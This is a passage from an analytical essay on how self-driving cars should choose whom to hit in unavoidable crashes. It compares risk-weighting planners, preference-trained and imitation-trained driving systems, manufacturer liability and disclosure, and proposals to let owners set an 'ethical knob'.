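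Both planners that considered risk were safer for everybody than the standard one. In a comparison of the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the car itself faced about as much danger under the ethical planner as under the selfish one. Other road users faced much less, especially pedestrians and cyclists, whose risk fell by more than the car's rose.

However, these risks are the planner's own estimates, which it was built to reduce, so the crashes in the simulations are better evidence. In those crashes, the total harm to people outside the car was about the same with the ethical planner as with the selfish one. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy between the estimated risks and the harm to inaccurate risk estimates and the small number of crashes. They may well be right, but then the simulations don't establish that the ethical planner makes people outside the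 car safer, only that it should if its estimates are good.

The researchers also left out the responsibility term because they couldn't sensibly judge who was responsible for a collision when the simulated road users followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car. Anyone who thinks people should bear more of a danger they create would want this term tested first.

The simulations mainly show how the planner balances the safety of passengers against that of people outside the car. The results combine all 2,000 scenarios, so they don't show how often the planner hit one person to avoid hitting several, or whether it turned towards people who had been safe. As of early 2023, the planner had been tested only in simulation, and the researchers' university, TUM, was planning to try it on the road in a research vehicle called EDGAR (TUM, 2023).

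### Learning the preference from two people

Mbrice and colleagues avoided the need to agree on weights by training their Ethical Decision Head, the experimental system described earlier, on people's judgments.

The researchers wrote 200 crash scenarios and encoded each as 40 numbers, including the car's speed, the number of passengers and the number of pedestrians on each path. They used 160 for training and 40 for testing. For each scenario, a rulebook gave the action that would hit the fewest pedestrians. The researchers judged the system by this rulebook, but the two raters who supplied the preferences didn't see applying it as their task.

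The reward model, which learned to predict the raters' choices, gives each outcome a score, and the gap between two scores determines the probability that a rater will prefer outcome A to outcome B:

probability of preferring A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If raters prefer swerving to hitting the five in nine comparisons out of ten, the model learns to score swerving about 2.2 points higher. If one of two raters always wants the car to swerve and the other never does, the model learns to score the two options equally. The difference in scores reflects how consistently people agree, not how much is at stake. If raters always prefer one death to two and always prefer one death to five, their answers do little to train the model to treat the choice between one and five as more important.

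Mbrice and colleagues then trained the driving system on the scenarios for two million steps. The learned scores made up 70 per cent of its reward, and fixed safety rules made up the rest. They switched off the reward terms described earlier, including the −100 for swerving into someone. For comparison, they trained another version on a fixed reward, without raters.

In testing, the version trained on human preferences agreed with the rulebook in 17 of 40 scenarios (42.5 per cent). The directly trained version reached 90.3 per cent, but that was the peak of a training curve rather than a test score, so the comparison slightly exaggerates the difference. The training curve for the version trained on human preferences levelled off near 50 per cent.

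It couldn't have done better than that, because it never swerved left, and swerving left was correct in 100 of the 200 scenarios. Going straight was correct in 60 and swerving right in 40. A program that swerved left every time, without using any information about the road, would have got half the scenarios right.

### Moral preference or faulty training?

Mbrice and colleagues think the system learned what the raters wanted. They report that it chose self-sacrifice over minimising casualties in about half the scenarios, and they infer that the raters rewarded apparent heroism. They also point to omission bias, the well-documented tendency to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful inaction. On this reading, people say they want a car to save the greater number but dislike watching it steer into somebody.

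Omission bias could certainly influence a reward model, but it doesn't explain why the system refused to swerve left and was willing to swerve right. Someone who objects to steering into a pedestrian should object equally to swerving left or right.

The test score makes this more puzzling. If the 40 test scenarios had the same mix of correct answers as the full set, the right answer was to swerve left in 20, go straight in 12 and swerve right in 8. The system could only have been right in the 20 that did not call for swerving left, and it was right in 17 of them. At most 12 of those correct answers can have come from going straight, so at least five must have come from swerving right. A system biased against swerving, or towards sacrificing its passengers, would be unlikely to follow the rulebook so closely in those 20 scenarios.

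The self-sacrifice explanation has another problem. Under the rulebook, the correct action is the one that hits the fewest *pedestrians*. A car that drives into a wall to spare people in the road sacrifices its passengers but still follows this rule, so self-sacrifice would normally have improved the system's score.

Overfitting is a more likely explanation. A model overfits when it learns accidental patterns in a small set of examples and applies them as general rules. The two raters might have seen a few left swerves that went badly for unrelated reasons. The training curves fit this explanation, since the score from the reward model levelled off while the outcomes, judged by the rulebook, kept getting worse. The graph's caption attributes this to overfitting to noise in the raters' preferences, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the system learned human ethics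 as people live it.

The trouble went away in the directly trained version, which had no learned reward, so the learned reward caused it. The comparison doesn't show whether the fault lay in the raters' values, in the model of those values, or in training the two systems together. It would help to swap left and right in every scenario and train the system again. If the raters disliked something about the outcomes, the system should now avoid swerving right. If it still avoids swerving left, the raters' morals are not the cause.

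Mbrice and colleagues also acknowledge that their finding applies only to these two raters, and that a larger group might average out individual quirks. More raters would make the reward more reliable but disagreement more common. When people are evenly divided, the reward model learns to score both options about equally, and the car's choice then depends on the fixed safety rules, which nobody asked the raters about.

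### Giving the car a budget for risk

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, combined training with the Munich formulas. Their system, EthicAR, learns by trial and error in a simulator that replays traffic Waymo recorded in six American cities. Li and Okhrin reward it for making progress, keeping to a suitable speed and arriving, and separately penalize it for the risk it creates. They calculate that risk from the total-risk, inequality and worst-harm terms, but leave out the responsibility term.

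The system is trained to maximise its expected reward, *J*, while keeping its expected cost, *D*, within a fixed budget, *B*. To do this, training maximises *J* − λ(*D* − *B*), where λ sets how heavily risk counts against reward. Training raises λ when the car exceeds its budget and lowers it when the car stays under it. Engineers therefore don't have to choose how to weigh safety against speed, although they still choose the budget and the weights on the three terms.

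Li and Okhrin report that EthicAR creates less risk than the systems they compared it with and still drives well. This result is encouraging for ordinary traffic but less so for the five-or-one case.

The budget limits average cost over all driving, so rare crashes barely affect it. Suppose a car faces the choice once in a million trips, and hitting the five adds four more units of cost than hitting the one. Choosing badly every time would add only 0.000004 units to the average trip. The car could offset that by driving slightly more carefully elsewhere and stay within its budget. Li and Okhrin ran into a version of this problem, because the cost was nearly always close to zero and their system learned little from rare dangerous moments. They trained it more often on the experiences it had predicted least accurately, which should help if the training data include something like the choice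 between five people and one.

The deduction from the reward is also the same for hitting five people as for hitting one. The car loses 15 points for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist and 10 for hitting another vehicle. Any preference for saving the greater number has to come from the separate penalty for risk.

A more basic limitation is that the system can track only four pedestrians and cyclists at a time. With five people ahead and one at the side, at least two of the six would go untracked. If it tracked the nearest four and all of them were in the lane, it would not account for the person at the roadside. It might swerve and kill that person, and somebody reviewing the crash could easily mistake this for a decision to save the five. Engineers could raise the limit, which was presumably set to keep the network small, but the example shows that an ordinary design decision can matter more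 than the ethical formula.

### Copying human drivers

Engineers train a network to imitate human driving by adjusting it until it responds to recorded scenes much as the human drivers did. This method needs neither weights nor raters.

The recordings would contain hardly any choices like the five-or-one case. At the rate guessed earlier, one death in 84 billion miles, a company with a billion miles of recordings would have about a 1 per cent chance of having even one. Near misses and minor collisions are much more common, so the network would learn from those. But Geisslinger and colleagues note that drivers in such moments act mostly on instinct. A driver who brakes hard and stays in the lane may seem to be refusing to endanger an uninvolved pedestrian, but may not have had time to turn the wheel.

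The method of imitation also matters. Suppose that in recordings of similar emergencies, 70 per cent of drivers braked in their lane and 30 per cent swerved two metres to the right. A network that always takes the most common action would never swerve. One that reproduces the whole range of human behaviour would swerve three times in ten. And one trained to minimise its average squared steering error would steer 0.6 metres to the right, because the average of the recorded actions gives the smallest error, even though no driver did that and it might not save anybody. (Engineers can avoid this by having the network predict several separate paths.)

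The network that swerves three times in ten is in effect a lottery. Its odds come from the reflexes of the recorded drivers, and they would depend on the number of people in the road only if those drivers had noticed the number and reacted to it. The five therefore don't necessarily get better odds than the one, whereas they would in the weighted lottery that Timmermann proposed.

Human reflexes also evolved to protect the person who has them. Drivers probably tend to steer away from whatever is about to hit them, even if this endangers someone else. A network trained to copy drivers could learn to protect the driver's seat by endangering a pedestrian, and nothing obvious would stop it from doing so when the seat is empty. This matters more when a car must choose between its passengers and people outside than when it must choose between five pedestrians and one.

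Engineers can influence what the network learns by choosing whose driving it copies. They might use only recordings of careful drivers, or remove every recording that ends in a crash. But removing the crashes leaves the network with no examples of what to do when it can't avoid one, while keeping them means it learns from the drivers who crashed. Engineers could also let the network propose several paths and use something like the Munich formula to choose between them. That would make the car more predictable, but somebody would again have to set the weights.

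Even without a formula, engineers can learn a lot about a trained network by experiment. They can run it through the same simulated crash thousands of times, changing one thing at a time, such as adding people to the lane one by one, moving the single pedestrian from the right to the left, or replacing the people with mannequins. They might discover that the car swerves to spare five people but not four, although nobody chose that threshold.

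## Leaving the choice to manufacturers and engineers

If engineers discover in simulation that their car swerves to spare five people but not four, they have to keep that threshold or change it. If the law doesn't settle the choice, the manufacturer makes it by default. There are good reasons to leave the decision to manufacturers, but those reasons are much stronger for some parts of it than for others.

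### What makers can do that others can't

A car's manufacturer knows the most about what the car can do. Whether swerving saves lives depends on how often the software swerves by mistake, and only the manufacturer has the sensor logs and simulations to estimate that rate. If a parliament required cars to swerve without knowing the rate, the law might increase deaths.

Makers can also correct mistakes quickly. If a car turns out to swerve for mannequins, engineers can send new software to every car of that model, while a legislature may take years to amend a statute. Makers also pay for the harm their cars cause. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2017) expects developers and manufacturers to be the defendants in injury cases. The motoring journalist Michael Taylor (2016) reported in *Save the driver, says Benz* that Volvo and Audi had both promised by October 2016 to take full responsibility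 for any collisions their autonomous cars caused.

Besides, engineers have to program the car to do something in an unavoidable crash, even while the law is unclear. Germany passed the first comprehensive national law on self-driving cars in 2021, but Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, point out that the act doesn't settle whether a car in such a crash may hit a jaywalker rather than somebody obeying the law. They also want a clear statement on whether the car may consider how many people it would hit.

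### What liability would make the car do

A company could program a car without a moral theory by working out what each kind of crash would cost it. Casey (2017), in *Amoral Machines*, predicts that profit-maximising companies will do this. He borrows the idea from the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in 1897 that a man who cares nothing for ethics still wants to avoid paying damages and going to jail. A company that thinks this way tries to reduce only the harm that a court would make it pay for.

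In Casey's example, five teenagers chase a ball into the road from behind parked cars. The car can hit them or swerve so hard that it overturns with its passenger inside. If the law makes the company pay for everyone its cars injure, five payouts cost more than one, so the car should swerve to minimize what the company pays. If the law instead denies compensation to victims whose own carelessness contributed to the crash, the company would have to compensate the passenger but not the teenagers. The car should then hit the teenagers, even though, as Casey argues, the two cases are morally identical.

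The same reasoning applies to the empty car. Suppose the five ran out carelessly, that everyone the car hits dies, and that full compensation for a death is $5 million.

| What the law requires | Cost of hitting the five | Cost of hitting the one | Cheaper for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full payment for every victim | $25 million | $5 million | Swerving |
| No payment to careless victims | Nothing | $5 million | Staying in lane |
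| Careless victims lose a share, here 40 per cent | $15 million | $5 million | Swerving |

Under the third rule, staying in lane is cheaper only if the five bear more than 80 per cent of the blame. Most American states now reduce a careless victim's compensation instead of cancelling it, although many cancel it if the victim's share of the blame is above a certain level.

Even when swerving is cheaper, the company is minimising payouts rather than following the greater-number rule. American courts usually base compensation for a death partly on what the victim would have earned, so killing one young surgeon could cost the company more than killing five pensioners. A survivor who needs lifelong care can also cost more than someone who dies. Cars can't recognise surgeons, but a company that cared only about payouts would want them to take such differences into account.

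Juries may also punish a manufacturer for making the calculation at all. Ford's Pinto, a small car of the 1970s, could catch fire when hit from behind, and Ford became notorious for comparing the cost of preventing fuel fires with a dollar value for the deaths. Smith summarises *The Trolley and the Pinto* (2017) in *Publications*, an annotated list of his work. He would replace the certain deaths of the trolley problem with risks, but warns that programmers may still have to make value judgments, which could inflame juries or the public as Ford's did. Ken Shotts said in an interview with Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) that the liability system punishes harmful acts more severely than harmful omissions.

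Suppose a jury reads the rule that made the car swerve towards the person at the roadside and adds $30 million in punitive damages. Swerving would then cost the company $35 million, compared with $25 million for staying in lane. Even a company that must pay for every victim would keep its cars in their lanes, and it would have a reason never to write down the comparison.

Liability would probably have little influence on such a rare choice, though. At the rate guessed earlier, a company whose cars drove a billion miles a year would face it about once every 84 years. Swerving would save the company at most $20 million each time, or an average of roughly $240,000 a year, and one mistaken swerve that killed somebody would cancel about twenty years of savings.

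Liability probably matters more for choices that cars make constantly. Casey mentions the speed of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Tesla's engineers could have chosen any speed, each with slightly different risks for passengers and other people, but most of us assume they looked up the legal limit.

If Casey is right, manufacturers would mostly apply decisions that legislators and courts had already made, often without self-driving cars in mind. He accepts this and thinks anyone who dislikes how the cars behave should change the law instead of lecturing engineers. Smith and Matthew Wansley took a similar approach in *Regulating Robotaxis* (2025), which proposes making companies bear more of the costs their cars impose on other people.

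### Whether a written rule is premeditated killing

In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* (2016), Patrick Lin thinks manufacturers may face prosecution as well as damages. A driver who swerves in panic and kills somebody will probably not be prosecuted for that alone. But programmers and manufacturers, Lin writes, "do not operate under the sanctuary of reasonable instincts", because they have plenty of time to think.

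Lin imagines a self-driving car stopped at a junction while children cross in front of it. A truck is about to hit it from behind, which might give its passenger whiplash. The software steers the car out of the way to the right, and the truck hits the children. Lin thinks this might count as premeditated homicide if the programmer knew it could happen, and as gross negligence if not. Stanford CIS's *Should a driverless car kill the kid or the retiree?* quotes him describing premeditation as the difference between manslaughter and murder.

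A murder charge seems far-fetched, because the programmer hopes that the rule will never apply and expects it to save more people than it kills. But good motives might not be a complete defence, since many legal systems treat a person who knows that an act will almost certainly kill as having intended the death. A programmer whose car turns towards somebody it has a 90 per cent chance of hitting knows what will probably happen. This weakens LexBlog's argument that, because nobody knows until after a crash whether it was fatal, nobody will ever program a car to kill. Lin himself called the subject "untested law" at a dinner during the 2016 Los Angeles Auto Show, according to the World Economic Forum's *How self-driving cars can crash ethically*.

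Premeditation isn't a reason to prefer one rule over another, because the five deaths caused by programming a car to stay in its lane would be as premeditated as the one caused by programming it to swerve. A company can't avoid blame by never considering the case, because that would be negligence, the other possibility Lin raises. He concludes that people with time to think have a responsibility to make better decisions than drivers who react by reflex.

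### What engineers know and what they may decide

In another of Lin's cases, a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Engineers can establish that the rider with the helmet is more likely to survive, so a car that minimises harm will hit the rider who took more care. But they can't use crash tests to determine whether this is fair. Lin argues that people can't discover values such as fairness through science and engineering, and have to stipulate them and ideally agree on them. In Robohub, Smith recalled his 2012 warning that there isn't always a single right choice in designing these cars, and that engineers shouldn't presume they always know what it is.

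Engineers have sometimes given moral answers that sound technical. According to Ethics Alarms (2017), Sebastian Thrun, who had led Google's self-driving car project, said in 2014 that its car would hit the smaller thing. This rule is sensible if the choice is between a lorry and a bin, but not if it is between a lorry and a cyclist.

The more serious objection is that the people at risk never gave manufacturers the authority to make this choice. Unlike customers, who can buy another brand, pedestrians can't choose which cars drive past them. Kirchmair argues that companies and private individuals may not make life-or-death decisions except in emergencies, such as when their own lives are at stake, so the law has to make this decision. Kriebitz and colleagues also think the public sector should settle the question.

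The objection that manufacturers lack a mandate would, taken literally, rule out much of ordinary car design. A company that builds a taller, heavier car makes it more dangerous to pedestrians who never agreed to it, yet few people think a parliament should vote on each new design. Perhaps we tolerate such decisions because companies make them within public safety standards, and because anyone can see the car and complain about it. A secret weight in a trajectory planner, with no standard to limit it, meets neither condition. The lack of a mandate is therefore a stronger argument against manufacturers having the last word, or deciding in private, than against their deciding anything.

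Keeping engineers out of the decision would also be difficult. Even if a parliament decided how much each life counts, engineers would still set limits such as how many people EthicAR can track.

Manufacturers also have a commercial interest in whom a car saves, because passengers are their customers. This interest matters a great deal when saving pedestrians would kill a passenger, but hardly at all when an empty car must hit either five pedestrians or one, since none of the six is a customer.

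### What Mercedes announced and withdrew

Taylor interviewed Christoph von Hugo, who managed driver assistance and active safety at Mercedes-Benz, at the Paris motor show. An Australian motoring website published the interview on 5 October 2016. Von Hugo said that if you know you can save at least one person, you should save that one, and added, "Save the one in the car."

Von Hugo's reason was that, although a car could sacrifice itself to spare people outside, nobody knows what will happen to those people afterwards in a complicated crash. "So you save the ones you know you can save," he said. He also thought the question would matter less than people believed, and said that 99 per cent of the engineering work went into preventing such situations. Taylor presented this as an unequivocal answer to the choice between a car's passengers and an errant pedestrian, "or 10 pedestrians". Taylor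 added the ten pedestrians, who don't appear in von Hugo's quoted remarks.

Car and Driver ran the story on 7 October, also under Taylor's name. New Hampshire Public Radio (2016) repeated the magazine's claim that Mercedes's future self-driving cars would "prioritize saving the people they carry". In Fortune on 15 October, Morris (2016) wrote that the cars would do so even if it meant sacrificing pedestrians. Casey later put Morris's paraphrase in quotation marks as something von Hugo had implied.

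Daimler, which owned Mercedes, issued a correction on 18 October, which Jalopnik printed in full in *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians*. Daimler denied that programmers or automated systems are "entitled to weigh the value of human lives". It said it had never made a decision in favour of a car's occupants, and that German law doesn't permit a decision for one person and against another. It called for a broad international discussion and promised to follow both the law and whatever society found acceptable.

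Daimler also complained that von Hugo had been misquoted. Mercedes told Jalopnik that the published interview had left out some of his words, but the statement didn't supply them. When Jalopnik contacted Car and Driver, nobody had told the magazine that anything was wrong. In 2023, Kirchmair was still citing the announcement as something the law must stop.

Von Hugo's argument was better than the headlines suggested, because it concerned probabilities and not whose life is worth more. Suppose a car can either save its one passenger for certain or sacrifice him and give each of five pedestrians a chance *q* of surviving. Sacrificing him saves 5*q* people on average, so protecting him saves more only if *q* is below 20 per cent. With Taylor's ten pedestrians, *q* would have to be below 10 per cent. A pedestrian whom the car manages to miss usually has a far better chance than that. Uncertainty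 could therefore justify protecting the passenger in some crashes, but not as a general policy. (Since 2022 EU rules have barred makers from putting life outside a fully automated vehicle below life inside it, according to Comenius Blog's *Top priority* (2024).)

### Whether a maker can decline to choose

Daimler implied in its correction that a company can avoid making the choice. But Motor Authority observed that cautious driving won't completely solve the problem of what to do when a crash is unavoidable.

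A company that has every car brake in its lane, however many people are ahead, avoids weighing lives but still decides who gets hit. When five people are in the lane, its cars will hit the five, and its engineers know this before the company sells a car. In Robohub, Smith suggested giving weights to a few general rules, such as slowing down, avoiding humans and staying in the lane. He admitted that this approach would accept some failures to get the larger benefits of automation sooner, and a company that follows his advice is deciding which failures to accept.

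Braking isn't a neutral choice even when nobody is at the roadside. Lin points out that braking hard on a wet road, or with a truck close behind, may be more dangerous than steering round an obstacle. The software also can't simply hand control to a person. An empty car has nobody to take over, and Lin cites simulator studies in which drivers needed up to 40 seconds to regain awareness of the road, while a typical accident allows one or two.

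A company that trains a network on human driving can more plausibly say it made no choice, since none of its engineers wrote a rule for choosing between five people and one. Yet the company chose the recordings, and it also chooses whether to test what the network would do in such a case. If tests show that the network hits the five and the company sells the car anyway, it has accepted that behaviour almost as if an engineer had programmed it.

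A carmaker can foresee a death without being the one who decided it. Every carmaker foresees that drunk drivers will kill people with its cars, but those drivers choose to drive drunk. When a self-driving car hits five pedestrians, no driver has made a choice between the maker's programming and the deaths. It also matters whether the maker had a better option. If programming cars to swerve would kill more people through mistaken swerves than it saved through justified ones, a company that programs its cars not to swerve hasn't meaningfully chosen five deaths over one.

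Lin describes a case in which someone is driving a car manually and is about to run over five pedestrians. The car's crash-avoidance system takes control and swerves, killing one person. The manufacturer may be responsible for that death. If it had never installed the system, the driver would have killed the five, and the manufacturer might have had no responsibility for their deaths. A manufacturer that worried mainly about lawsuits might therefore leave the system out, although four more people would then die in this crash.

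Software updates make it harder for a company to deny responsibility for what its cars do. The first time a car hits five people and spares one, the company may be able to show that it didn't expect this. If it leaves the software unchanged, it can't make the same claim the second time. In a 2014 paper, Smith argued that as sellers gain more information about and control over their products, their obligations to the people those products endanger could expand considerably.

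### What companies disclose

Lin advises manufacturers to publish their cars' ethics programming and be ready to defend it, according to Stanford CIS's *Automated cars and AI*. He thinks manufacturers should prepare the wider public as well as their customers, because people who never ride in the cars may also become victims.

In 2025 and 2026, companies described some of their cars' behaviour, as in Elluswamy's post on Tesla's mini-trolley problems and in Waymo's comparisons with its simulated driver. Von Hugo, still at Mercedes, took Baldwin on a drive in San Francisco to demonstrate a new driver-assistance system, which Mercedes calls a co-driver rather than autonomous driving (*Riding Along with Mercedes and its in-city driver assistance system*, 2026). The car subtly moved over when a pedestrian seemed about to step into the street. A bystander could not tell from any of these descriptions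 whether a car would turn towards her to save five others.

LexBlog gave a more specific account of Google's earlier car, saying it prioritized avoiding pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, then fixed objects. A passenger could infer that the car would hit a wall rather than a pedestrian. But all six people in the five-or-one case are on foot, so this order doesn't settle whether the car would hit the five or the one.

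Manufacturers have reasons not to go further. As Jalopnik explained, a company that promises to protect its passengers sounds almost monstrous, while one that promises to protect pedestrians tells its customers that their car might kill them. Von Hugo gave a fairly clear answer, and his employer disowned it within two weeks. If Smith is right about the Pinto, a published formula could also turn a jury against the company that wrote it.

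People might not learn enough from a published formula anyway. The Munich researchers released their planner's code, but a reader would also need to know which people the system tracks and which paths it discards without scoring. A company that uses a single trained network may have no formula to release. It could instead publish test results, such as how often the car turned towards a lone pedestrian in 10,000 simulated crashes with between one and ten people ahead. Outsiders could compare companies only if they all tested the same crashes, which no single company can arrange.

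## Leaving the choice to owners and passengers

A manufacturer that doesn't want to defend its own rule for whom to save could let each customer choose one. Jason Millar, a philosopher then teaching at Carleton University, argued in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014) that in some crashes the person in the car has a better moral claim to choose than the people who designed it.

### The tunnel problem

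Millar asked readers to imagine riding in a self-driving car on a single-lane mountain road. Just before a narrow tunnel, a child runs into the road and trips. The car can either hit the child or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill its passenger.

Millar thought no answer to this problem is right for everyone, so a designer who picks one for every car is choosing arbitrarily. He compared the choice to end-of-life decisions in medicine. A patient with cancer decides whether to have chemotherapy, and a dying patient decides whether doctors should try to restart her heart. Doctors know more about the odds, but that doesn't entitle them to decide for the patient. Medical ethicists call it paternalism when doctors impose a treatment without consent, and Millar warned that cars could subject their users to "paternalism by design".

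He expected people to choose differently. A very old driver might always give her life for a child's, an animal lover might hit the wall to spare a deer, and most people might not want to swerve at all. He considered all of these choices reasonable.

The passenger would have to choose in advance because, as the Oxford philosophy blog Practical Ethics pointed out, there may be no time to press an override button. Patients also make some decisions in advance, such as refusing resuscitation, but usually after talking to a doctor about an illness they have or may well get. A car owner would be choosing for a crash that will almost certainly never happen. Doctors can presume consent to minor things, and Millar suggested that car designers likewise ask only about choices serious enough to need explicit consent.

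The Open Roboethics Initiative, a think tank, then polled the website's readers with Millar's help. According to Robohub's *If death by autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* (2014), 64 per cent wanted the car to hit the child and 36 per cent wanted it to swerve. When asked who should decide what the car does, 44 per cent chose the passenger, 33 per cent lawmakers and 12 per cent manufacturers or designers.

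These figures are weak evidence of what the public thinks. Just over 110 people answered, 93 of them men, and all were readers of a robotics website who volunteered to take part. About a dozen more people chose the passenger than chose lawmakers. The poll also asked readers to imagine themselves as the passenger, and the results might have been different if they had imagined being the child's parents.

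In Robohub's *My (autonomous) car, my safety* (2014), 55 per cent of the reasons people gave for letting the passenger decide were about the freedom to make life-and-death decisions. 12 per cent were about the passenger being most affected, although the child is surely affected just as much, and 10 per cent were about ownership. People who preferred lawmakers mostly cited impartiality, democratic legitimacy or the need for every car to follow the same rules.

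### The ethical knob

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, worked out what such a control might look like and how the law would treat it. Their knob has three settings. In altruist mode, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save people outside. In egoist mode, it always sacrifices people outside to save its passengers. In impartial mode, everyone counts equally and the car minimises deaths. If the numbers are equal, it follows a default or chooses at random.

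The three settings are enough only if it is certain who will die. For uncertain cases, Contissa and colleagues propose a knob that turns smoothly from 0 to 1. If a passenger sets the weight of her own life at *x*, the life of anyone outside the car has a weight of 1 − *x*. The car multiplies each weight by the probability of death and takes the path with the lower score.

Suppose a passenger chooses 0.6. Swerving has a 50 per cent chance of killing her, and going straight has a 90 per cent chance of killing a pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and going straight scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's chance of dying were 70 per cent, going straight would score 0.28 and the car would hit him, although an impartial car would still swerve.

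When several people are outside the car, it multiplies their score by the number of people. If it is certain to kill either its one passenger or five pedestrians, it protects the passenger only if *x* is greater than 5(1 − *x*), which requires a setting above about 0.83.

The main legal advantage is that the person who chooses is also the person in danger. A human driver who hits a pedestrian to save his own life may be able to plead necessity, but a programmer, whose life was never at risk, may not. Contissa and colleagues argue that a passenger who has set the knob may be able to use the defence. The passenger could still owe compensation, and insurers would presumably charge more for the egoist setting. The manufacturer would have little liability beyond what it has for an ordinary car, unless it built a knob that allowed illegal settings.

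The defence may fail for two reasons. First, somebody who turns a knob at home the week before a crash isn't in an emergency, and neither is Wörner's programmer. Contissa and colleagues reply that the passenger's life is at stake in the crash and that she anticipated this when she chose. Second, they also say that the harm must be in proportion to the danger, and killing five people to save one doesn't seem to meet that requirement.

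They question whether the law should accept extreme settings. With the knob at 0.95, a car would hit and kill a pedestrian rather than give its passenger a 10 per cent chance of dying, because it would weigh the pedestrian's certain death at 0.05 and the passenger's risk at 0.095. They conclude that each legal system would have to set a limit on selfishness. Someone other than the passenger would therefore still have to decide how far the knob can turn.

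### What a passenger can consent to

A patient may refuse a ventilator, but she can't have the doctors take one from the patient in the next bed. Consent gives her authority only over what happens to her own body. That isn't enough to support Millar's argument, because the child's life also depends on the choice.

In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović objects to selfish settings because we can't reasonably presume that people on a pavement or crossing have agreed to die so that a passenger can live. He also argues that a car with these settings uses them merely as a means. That claim is more doubtful, but the objection about consent doesn't depend on it.

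Part of Millar's case still holds. If a passenger is alone, her consent can justify having the car hit the wall, because she is giving up her own life, but asking it to hit the child is a decision about someone else's. Consent can therefore support the altruist end of the knob much better than the egoist end. Even at the altruist end, she can consent only for herself. With five people in the car and one pedestrian ahead, altruist mode would kill all five, including any children.

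Millar's argument also relied on there being no correct answer. Disagreement may be a good reason to let people decide for themselves when the result affects only them, but we often want a common rule when it affects others. Drivers disagree about how fast it is reasonable to drive past a school, but we don't let each of them set the speed limit.

Consent gives even less reason to let the owner decide in the five-or-one case. The car is empty, so its owner isn't facing an end-of-life decision, and all six people in danger are strangers to her. Contissa and colleagues agree that the knob should have no effect when no passenger's life is at stake. They think the car should then minimise deaths, because someone who chooses beforehand can't claim that she merely let the car continue on its course.

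An owner might still object on grounds of conscience. If she believes it is wrong to turn a car on somebody who was safe, she may not want her own car to do it, even while she is at home. This is a serious moral concern, and some readers in the poll who chose to swerve said they wouldn't want to live with the guilt of the child's death. But if each car were set to follow its owner's conscience, whether the person at the roadside lived would depend on whose car came round the bend. Owners can also avoid the guilt by not buying the car, but the person at the roadside has no way to opt out of the risk.

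### When every owner chooses a selfish car

In 2017 Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued that letting owners choose would hurt the owners themselves by creating a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off than if nobody had acted selfishly.

An invented example shows how this happens. The Webers and the Rossis are families of six, and each has a self-driving car. Each family can choose a selfish setting, which protects whoever is inside, or an impartial one, which saves the greater number. In the first of two crashes, the Webers' car is carrying one Weber towards five Rossis and can miss them only by hitting a wall. The second crash is the same, but with the families swapped.

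| | The Rossis choose impartial | The Rossis choose selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **The Webers choose impartial** | Webers lose 1, Rossis lose 1 | Webers lose 6, Rossis lose 0 |
| **The Webers choose selfish** | Webers lose 0, Rossis lose 6 | Webers lose 5, Rossis lose 5 |

If the Rossis' car is impartial, the Webers lose nobody by choosing the selfish setting and one person by choosing the impartial one. If the Rossis' car is selfish, the Webers lose five people by choosing selfish and six by choosing impartial. The selfish setting saves one Weber whatever the Rossis choose, and the Rossis can reason the same way. But if both families choose selfish, each loses five people instead of the one it would lose if both chose impartial.

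The Webers and Rossis might be able to make a deal, but Gogoll and Müller's character Johanna can't, because she is playing against everyone else in traffic. *Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022), a set of slides on Gogoll and Müller's paper, gives a smaller example with three people in two cars, in which everybody is equally likely to be in either car. Minimising harm leads to one death, while selfish settings lead to 1.5 on average, presumably because one car holds two people and the other holds one, and either group is equally likely to die. Selfish settings therefore raise each person's risk of dying from a third to a half.

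Gogoll and Müller thought that even owners who started with impartial cars would eventually switch, once they noticed selfish owners taking advantage of them. They concluded that governments should require the same setting in every car, and Bracanović quotes the rule they proposed: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!" Bracanović accepts that this would save more lives than letting owners choose, but rejects it because the state would be sacrificing some people for others. (The German commission, too, was wary of outsiders prescribing the right choice when a driver's own life is at stake.)

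### What the game assumes

The result depends on the families caring little about each other. By choosing the impartial setting, the Webers lose one of their own and save five Rossis. If they valued a Rossi's life at more than a fifth of a Weber's, they would choose it without a law requiring it. More than a third of the readers in the poll said they would die for a single child, though they didn't have to act on their answer.

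The game's argument for a mandatory setting also requires more people outside the car than inside. In the tunnel problem, which Millar used, there is one person in the car and one in the road. If both families protect their own passengers, each loses a child who is in the road, and if both sacrifice their passengers, each loses a passenger. Neither setting saves more lives, so the game gives no reason to make one mandatory in this case.

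The game, like the ex ante argument for swerving, requires everyone to be likely to end up in both positions. If the Webers go everywhere by car and are never in front of the Rossis' car, they lose nobody with a selfish setting and one person with a mandatory impartial one. People without cars have no setting to choose but are exposed to everyone else's.

Requiring self-driving cars to minimise harm can also affect how many people adopt them. *Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), a working paper from the Munich research institute CESifo, models a regulator who faces this problem. The rule saves lives in the crashes that happen, but it discourages people from adopting cars that would have prevented other crashes. Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022) surveyed people in Britain and Japan for *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, and found that they were more willing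 to buy a driverless car if they could choose its ethical setting.

Even a small difference in sales could affect the number of deaths more than the setting does. Suppose a fleet of human-driven cars causes 100 deaths a year, a fully self-driving fleet with a mandatory setting would cause 10, and selfish settings would raise that to 11. If half the cars were self-driving under the mandatory rule, there would be 55 deaths. Letting owners choose would reduce the total if it raised the self-driving share from 50 per cent to at least 50.6 per cent. However, people may not buy what they say in surveys they would buy, and those who gain from the extra sales aren't necessarily the pedestrians whom selfish cars would hit.

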